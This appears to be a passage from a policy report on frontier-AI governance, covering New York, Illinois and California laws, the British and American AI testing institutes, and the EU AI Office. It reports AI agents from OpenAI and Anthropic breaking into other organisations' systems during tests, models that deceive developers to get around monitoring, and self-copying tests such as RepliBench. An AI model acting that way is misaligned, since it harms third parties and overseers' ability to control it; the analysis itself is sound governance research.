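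New York's law, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds as California's. The requirements for safety frameworks are also nearly identical, but companies have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The larger difference is that New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares.

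From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the company must renew it every two years. This resembles the registration that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, but without their conditions on testing and risk management. The office cannot refuse a company on the grounds that its model is dangerous. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing.

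The office can write rules to carry out the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, which gives it more discretion than any California agency has under SB 53. It can ask for more information, such as how a company responded after an incident, but it cannot decide that a new kind of harm is catastrophic.

In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the amendments, proposed a bill that would increase the office's powers by having it set minimum standards for companies' frameworks, so that they prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". LegiList's legislation-tracking page *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill still in committee. A supporter of the narrow-first strategy could cite the bill as an early attempt to widen the mandate, but the office had not yet begun work and so had no record to justify the change.

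### Illinois and compulsory audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), it is modelled on the California and New York laws. It assigns oversight to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Companies must file disclosure statements and report incidents from 1 January 2027. Safety frameworks and annual independent audits become compulsory a year later.

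Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

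The auditor checks whether the company complied with its duties, including its own framework, but not whether the model is safe. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards only if its model can guide a beginner through every step of making a pathogen. Its tests show that the model can solve the two hardest steps for a biology graduate. The company releases the model without the safeguards, and the auditor can truthfully report that it kept its promise. Minimum standards like those in Gounardes's bill would address this weakness, because the company would no longer set its own standard.

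The votes in Illinois help to explain California's veto of SB 1047. Like SB 1047, Illinois's SB 315 required annual independent audits. The Illinois Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and the House by 110 to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Both chambers voted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack did not affect the votes. Audit requirements alone do not seem to stop a bill from passing. SB 1047's ban on risky releases and its liability for damages are more likely reasons for the veto, though Illinois also has fewer leading AI companies to lose than California.

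### Who can change the definitions

| Law | Changing which models it covers | Changing which harms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, by yearly regulation with the board's approval | Legislature, though the catch-all clause covered some unnamed harms |
| SB 53, California | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 | Legislature, with no required review |
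| RAISE Act, New York | Legislature, with yearly reports from the new office from 2028 | Legislature, with the same reports |
| SB 315, Illinois | Legislature, with yearly reports from the emergency agency from 2029 | Legislature, with the same reports |

SB 1047 was the only one of the four that let an agency change the trigger, and only in part. The agency could change the threshold for the number of operations, but it could not lower the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. If the price of computing fell by half, a 10^26-operation run that had cost $110 million would cost $55 million and no longer be covered, even if the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations.

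California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It need not review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The department could tell legislators that a 10^26 threshold is out of date, but no one is assigned to tell them if the list omits a new danger. New York's office and the Illinois agency may recommend changes to any part of their laws. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions, but the enacted law does not.

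The matching definitions may also make it harder to change any one of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard. A company can prepare one framework for all three states, and would lose some of that convenience if New York added, say, harm from a model's mistakes in running infrastructure. Unless the other states did the same, companies would have a good argument against the change. Several bills pending in Congress would either copy the definitions or pre-empt the state laws.

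### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the state's most important case against a frontier developer so far relies on older and broader laws.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

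The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

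SB 53 is also hard to apply to the attack. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and nobody died in the attack. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions.

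Like the FTC, Bonta is relying on an open-ended law against unfair practices. This leaves the company uncertain, because a court will decide after the fact what precautions were adequate. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Companies' duties under SB 53 are clearer in advance, but they consist largely of promises the companies write themselves.

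Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This should give some idea of how many incidents developers thought the law required them to report.

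## The British and American AI testing institutes

California, New York and Illinois leave developers to test their own models and report the results. In 2023 Britain and the United States set up government institutes to do some of the testing themselves. Each government created its institute by executive decision rather than legislation, and gave it the broad subject of advanced AI safety but no power to compel companies. This was the version of the narrow-first strategy that starts with study and testing and leaves enforcement for later.

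### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about the race to build superhuman AI, became its chairman in June. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

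The British institute's mission, according to its founding policy paper, was to keep rapid advances in AI from taking Britain and the rest of the world by surprise. The paper gave the institute four subjects to test: abilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. These were priorities rather than limits, so the mandate was general-purpose. Ministers also said that the institute was not a regulator.

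The institute depended on companies' goodwill for access. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not given the institute access before release. Access later improved, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

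On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work would not change.

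The institute's later work mostly supports him. Its May 2025 research agenda covered autonomous systems, AI's influence on people's beliefs, and alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. In April it had published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. The tests cover separate steps, such as renting a server or obtaining a model's weights, because a model that can do all of them might escape its developer's control. The best model tested succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. In July the government and its foreign and private partners launched the Alignment Project, which offered outside researchers £15 million in grants.

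A closed list of threats would have excluded most of this work. The February announcement named only dangers from human attackers and criminals but did not forbid other research, so the institute could expand its work on alignment without a vote in Parliament. This freedom is also a weakness, because a later minister could end that research just as easily.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November of that year, Kyle said he would legislate to make their voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced such a bill by September 2026.

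### The American institute and its first renaming

The Commerce Department created the American institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not usually regulate. Its stated mission was at least as broad as the British institute's, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

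In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for telling the public how the models were tested or what the tests found.

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, but the American institute remained in place. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

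The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It did not mention loss of control or individual rights. The mandate was not limited to the three examples, but the word "demonstrable" discouraged work on dangers that had not yet appeared, which are the ones a government most needs to test for early.

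Lutnick also gave the center new tasks. It would look for security flaws and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* adds that it would coordinate with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and represent the United States in international discussions on AI governance. It would remain industry's main contact in the government for testing, a role it still has, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

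Lutnick's wording gave the center a conflict between promotion and safety like the one the Atomic Energy Commission had. The conflict is milder because the center cannot license anything, but officials could still soften or delay a finding that would embarrass an American company.

The center nevertheless kept testing. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them. The agreement gives the test results practical effect without a regulatory statute, because the government can decline to buy a model that does badly.

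The American center had much weaker funding and leadership than the British institute. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute reported having more than 100 technical staff by 2025, while the American center has lost staff. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since also been the center's acting director.

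### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. Its third section creates a process for examining new models, but the center does not run it.

Agencies first develop a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days.

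Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump ruled out using this section to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.

The trigger depends only on cyber ability. The NSA could designate a new model that finds software flaws better than most specialists. It could not designate a model that is poor at hacking but can guide a novice through making a pathogen, even if government biologists considered that model dangerous. The order is therefore narrower than any of the lists in the Romney proposals, though the center could still examine the second model under its own agreements.

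The Congressional Research Service identifies several weaknesses in the order. Major developers may decline to take part, agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Trump also provided no new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It recommends that research centers that work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

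Secrecy is easier to defend for cyber tests than for most others, because published questions could help attackers, and developers could train models to do well on them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish its standard for judging the results, or let outsiders with security clearances check them.

The government can also influence companies outside the voluntary process. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies know that officials may act against them whether or not they volunteer, which may persuade them to cooperate or make them reluctant to show officials what their models can do.

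Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The article also reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina raised the matter with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, in his *CAISI Letter* of 26 June 2026.

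The center has continued to publish. NIST lists later guidance on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation, a subject related to that summer's attack on Hugging Face. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that it developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, which could serve useful or harmful ends. About 30 frontier models averaged 50 percent accuracy, and the best reached 67 percent. The models answered most questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

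The halt therefore mainly affected the government's own assessments of particular models, which outsiders need most. Customers, legislators and rival experts can use a published evaluation to compare a company's claims with someone else's results, whereas guidance sets out how companies should behave.

### A new name and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so the center's subject did not change. Trump also asked his science adviser to draft a new definition for Congress, which could change the scope of later laws.

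On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* adds the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

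The Force has a very broad mandate. Trump wants it to keep the United States in the lead and to protect "the interests and improve the lives of all Americans". It will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. But its job is to coordinate other agencies and advise the President, and nothing in the announcement lets it test a model, stop a release or fine a company. Its members' agencies have such powers in their own fields, so the Force could matter a good deal if Clayton persuaded them to act together.

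Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's role. That period ends on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. By November the White House had confirmed that Trump had formally established the Force, and he had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a separate report on risks. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise its cases and liaise with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the department aims to prevent misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and to support innovation without burdensome rules.

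Ferguson's membership in the Force gives him conflicting roles. His commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over safety failures, while the Force exists partly to keep American companies ahead. Clayton expressed a similar concern, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Safety and staying ahead conflict when a careful test would delay a product, although a member of the Force could argue that safety helps companies stay ahead because a serious accident would set the whole industry back.

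The center's position has become less clear. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that displease the industry. Others think the center could gain money and influence by working closer to the President. Both could happen, but the public would have trouble noticing softened findings as long as the center does not publish its evaluations.

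### How the mandates changed without a statute

| Change | Hazards | Tasks | Effect on the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025 | Criminal misuse added; bias and free speech dropped | Testing and research continue | Slightly narrower in the announcement, but research on loss of control grew |
| United States, June 2025 | Focus on demonstrable security risks | Promotion of American innovation and review of foreign systems added | Narrower hazards, more tasks |
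| United States, June 2026 | Cyber abilities only, in the new process | NSA leads the new review; CAISI told to stop publishing evaluations | Narrower role for CAISI |
| United States, September 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | New name only |

Neither institute gained a power to compel, which would have widened its mandate more than any other change. The British institute built up a large staff and a record of testing, but legislation did not follow. That is evidence against the narrow-first strategy, though only three years have passed, and the Food and Drug Administration waited much longer for some of its powers.

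The lack of a statute had advantages at first. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months, and both governments could hire specialists before agreeing on what to regulate. The British institute could also extend its work to alignment and self-copying as the science developed. A law drafted in 2023 might have fixed a list of threats before anyone had useful tests for others.

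The drawback was that officials could change the American center's priorities, leadership and publications with little public debate. A law could require the center to publish its findings, set a fixed term for its director and name the hazards it must test for. The law could not guarantee much money, because Congress decides funding separately. After the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026, it also might not protect the director from dismissal if the center had executive powers.

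The British case makes it harder to blame the American institute's problems entirely on the missing statute. The British institute had no more legal protection than the American one, yet it had a much larger budget and kept publishing. Successive governments supported it, and a British government with a majority can usually change a law as well as a policy. A statute would probably have helped more in the United States, where one administration built the institute and the next distrusted it.

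### Plans to turn an institute into a regulator

ControlAI, an advocacy group that fears superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, made the most ambitious proposal. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written while the American body was still called the AI Safety Institute, proposed making that body an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would lead the agency, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it.

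The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models that use more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold for a frontier model
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second
- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model

The second threshold is very low. A data centre at that limit would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to perform 10^25 operations. Its owner would still need a licence, so that developers can't spread a large training run across many small sites.

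ControlAI would also ban models of any size that can surpass people in general intelligence, escape their assigned environment or improve other AI systems. An expert board could revise the licensing thresholds and shut down a dangerous model. This mandate is close to a hybrid of the general-purpose and threat-specific kinds.

The proposal shows how much would have to change to turn a testing institute into a regulator. The ban on AI improving AI would cover work that leading companies already do. OpenAI reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. ControlAI would regard that as a reason for the ban, but enforcing it would mean stopping current projects or deciding which kinds of programming help count as AI improving AI.

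OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the June order, proposed a much weaker body. OpenAI wants Congress to write the center, then still called CAISI, into law, fund it, let it hire quickly, and have its director report to a cabinet member. The center would gain duties in stages as its staff and equipment grew. This is explicitly a narrow-first strategy, though it covers more hazards than Lutnick's. OpenAI includes cyber and CBRN threats, loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

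Once the center was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also wants Congress to pre-empt state laws on the same risks. The company has an obvious interest in this arrangement, which would replace three state laws with one federal law and leave it free to release a model that had done badly in testing. But the publication requirement is a substantial concession, because under the current agreements the public may never learn what government testers found.

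In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause and argues that its most important duties rely on methods that do not exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and even tests for cyber and CBRN abilities lack agreed standards. OpenAI would have the center develop these methods later with the companies it evaluates, which would give those companies influence over how the government judges them.

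Even in chemistry, a field with a long scientific history, an official cannot tell from a DualChem score of 67 percent how much a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon above the baseline that S. 5616 would have required the government to measure.

The deadline creates a second problem. If the center can evaluate only two models at a time and three companies submit models in the same month, the third model could reach the public unexamined, with no penalty for its developer. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity. She thinks that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, a well-funded government team might be faster and more independent than the network of private assessors OpenAI wants the center to certify.

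She worries most that Congress could pre-empt state laws in a single vote, while the center might need years to develop tests and train assessors. In the meantime, the state duties would be gone and the federal ones would not yet work. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the center shows it can do the job. Congress would also have to define "severe risk" precisely, because OpenAI uses the term throughout without defining it. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents count.

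The lack of testing methods is a reason to delay requiring models to pass a test, but developers can still be required to submit them for testing. The center can learn from early evaluations even if their results are uncertain, and developers can begin disclosing information at once, as Khan accepts. The lack of methods matters more for Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, which would let the government block or reverse a release. An official who does so must be able to explain to a company, and probably to a judge, why the model failed.

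## The European AI Office, with an open definition and four named risks

Khan complained that OpenAI's plan relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does define the risks it covers, in open-ended terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. A voluntary code, written by independent experts, names four risks that companies following it must always assess and sets out how to look for others. Together, the Act and the code give the Office a hybrid of a general-purpose and a threat-specific mandate.

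### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

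The definition mentions no particular weapon or accident, so it could cover the accidental blackout that California's law would miss. It could also cover discrimination in hiring across a continent, if the Commission could show that the harm depended on the capabilities of the most advanced models. That condition is the main reason the definition doesn't cover every harm that involves AI.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

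Developers of these models do not need a licence, but they have four duties under Article 55. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

| Part of the mandate | What European law and the code provide |
|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Any systemic risk, with four that companies following the code must always assess |
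| Coverage trigger | More than 10^25 operations in training, or designation by the Commission |
| Moment | Full assessment before release and monitoring afterwards; lawyers dispute how far the Act covers earlier testing |
| Powers | Information requests, evaluations, withdrawal of a model from the market, fines |
| Change | The Commission can amend the threshold and alert companies to new risks |

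### How the list came to have four entries

Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, appeared on 10 July 2025. It names four "specified systemic risks":

- CBRN attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging
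- loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers

The first draft, in November 2024, listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination in addition to the present four risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the four remained, and METR used the same headings in a sample safety framework based on that draft. Automated research now falls under loss of control, which covers models that create or improve other models on their own. Discrimination is now only one of many examples of other risks, although the entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people's protected characteristics, such as their ethnicity.

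The drafters had to take international approaches into account, and most of their list matches what leading developers already tested for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had reached a consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour. The drafters added manipulation. Chin's own list of catastrophic risks omits it but includes environmental and geopolitical risks, so experts who all focus on catastrophic risks can still disagree about whether manipulation belongs among them.

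The third draft of the code listed harms to fundamental rights and democracy only as risks that a company might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made a legal requirement optional, and rights groups made similar complaints. The final code did not lengthen the list of named risks, but it requires companies to follow a set process for finding other systemic risks. In that process they must draw on a list of examples that includes privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power.

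OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. A developer that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and find another way to show that it does. The drafters also state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### A risk outside the four, step by step

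Suppose that several power companies plan to use a developer's new model to run their grids. The worry is an honest mistake by the model. Its operators could still shut it down, nobody is attacking anything, and none of the four named risks fits. Under the code, the developer would take these steps:

1. **List possible risks.** The code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure, so grid failure belongs on the list. The developer must also consider accidents and near misses involving similar models, and any relevant warning from the AI Office or its scientific panel.
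2. **Examine the nature and sources of each risk.** A grid failure can happen quickly and spread from one network to the next. Its sources would include the model's unreliability and its access to physical systems.
3. **Decide whether the risk is systemic.** The developer applies the three conditions in the Act's definition.
4. **Write scenarios.** In one, the model misreads a broken sensor during a storm and disconnects lines in three countries.
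5. **Analyse the risk.** The developer studies past blackouts and tests the model on simulated grids, including open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. It then estimates probability and severity. A 1 percent chance each year of an outage that costs €5 billion is an expected loss of €50 million a year.
6. **Set a limit and compare.** The developer defines how much risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and checks whether the model is within the limit.
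7. **Act on the result.** If the risk is too high, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might, for example, require a human engineer to approve every disconnection.
8. **Report.** The AI Office normally receives a full report by the time the model goes on the market.

For the four named risks, the developer skips the first three steps because the code already classifies these risks as systemic. The rules for setting limits are also stricter. The developer must define measurable tiers of model capability for each named risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, such as a grid failure, it may use another kind of limit if tiers are unsuitable.

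An unnamed risk is most likely to be excluded at the third step. The developer could argue that an older, weaker model would make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The best reply is that power companies would trust only a very capable model with their grids. In its report to the Office, the developer must describe how it identified risks, but the code does not expressly require the developer to explain why it rejected each of the others.

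### Powers in force since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's limit for a single violation.

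These powers apply to every systemic risk, whether or not the code names it. The Commission also has more technical help than most new regulators. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the Act, the panel can alert the Office to a risk, and an alert can prompt an evaluation.

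The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about copyright and transparency.

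It is less clear whether these requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI product need not reply, but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes a power to require information, and each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

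Next, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

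The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had announced no model evaluation, order or fine under these rules.

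This is a cautious start, too cautious for some of the Act's supporters. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Office, but conceded that the Office had learned of some from the press and did not have a full picture. Under the code, a signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

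Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

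### Whether companies assess only what the code names

A developer that has tested for the four named risks has covered the risks the Office can most easily check. It has little commercial reason to spend money showing that its model might also disrupt power grids or worsen discrimination. If most developers stop there, the hybrid mandate will be threat-specific in practice.

Published safety frameworks give this worry some support. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while the code was still being drafted. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the final code listed it. The timing fits the idea that companies test for listed risks, though it does not prove that the code was the cause. Both frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and what models might do on their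 own, and neither gives discrimination or infrastructure accidents the same treatment.

METR's sample frameworks are a more hopeful sign, though they describe a hypothetical developer. METR (2025) revised its sample after the final code appeared, and the new version commits the developer to assess the four risks and identify "any additional systemic" ones. The open part of the code therefore changed what a careful drafter would write. But the sample describes the four categories in detail and leaves the developer to find any others.

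Public frameworks cannot show whether a company has assessed risks beyond the four named ones, because developers give their full report on each model to the AI Office. They must publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Office can find this out, but Virkkunen described first safety requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, not about how companies had searched for unnamed risks.

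Outsiders have few ways to report an omission. The Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security. Anonymous whistleblowers can report problems with those models, and companies that build products on them have a separate channel. A trade union that suspects a model of discriminating against job applicants would have to persuade a whistleblower or one of these companies to come forward, or write to the Office without any formal right to complain. The advocacy groups say in their letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

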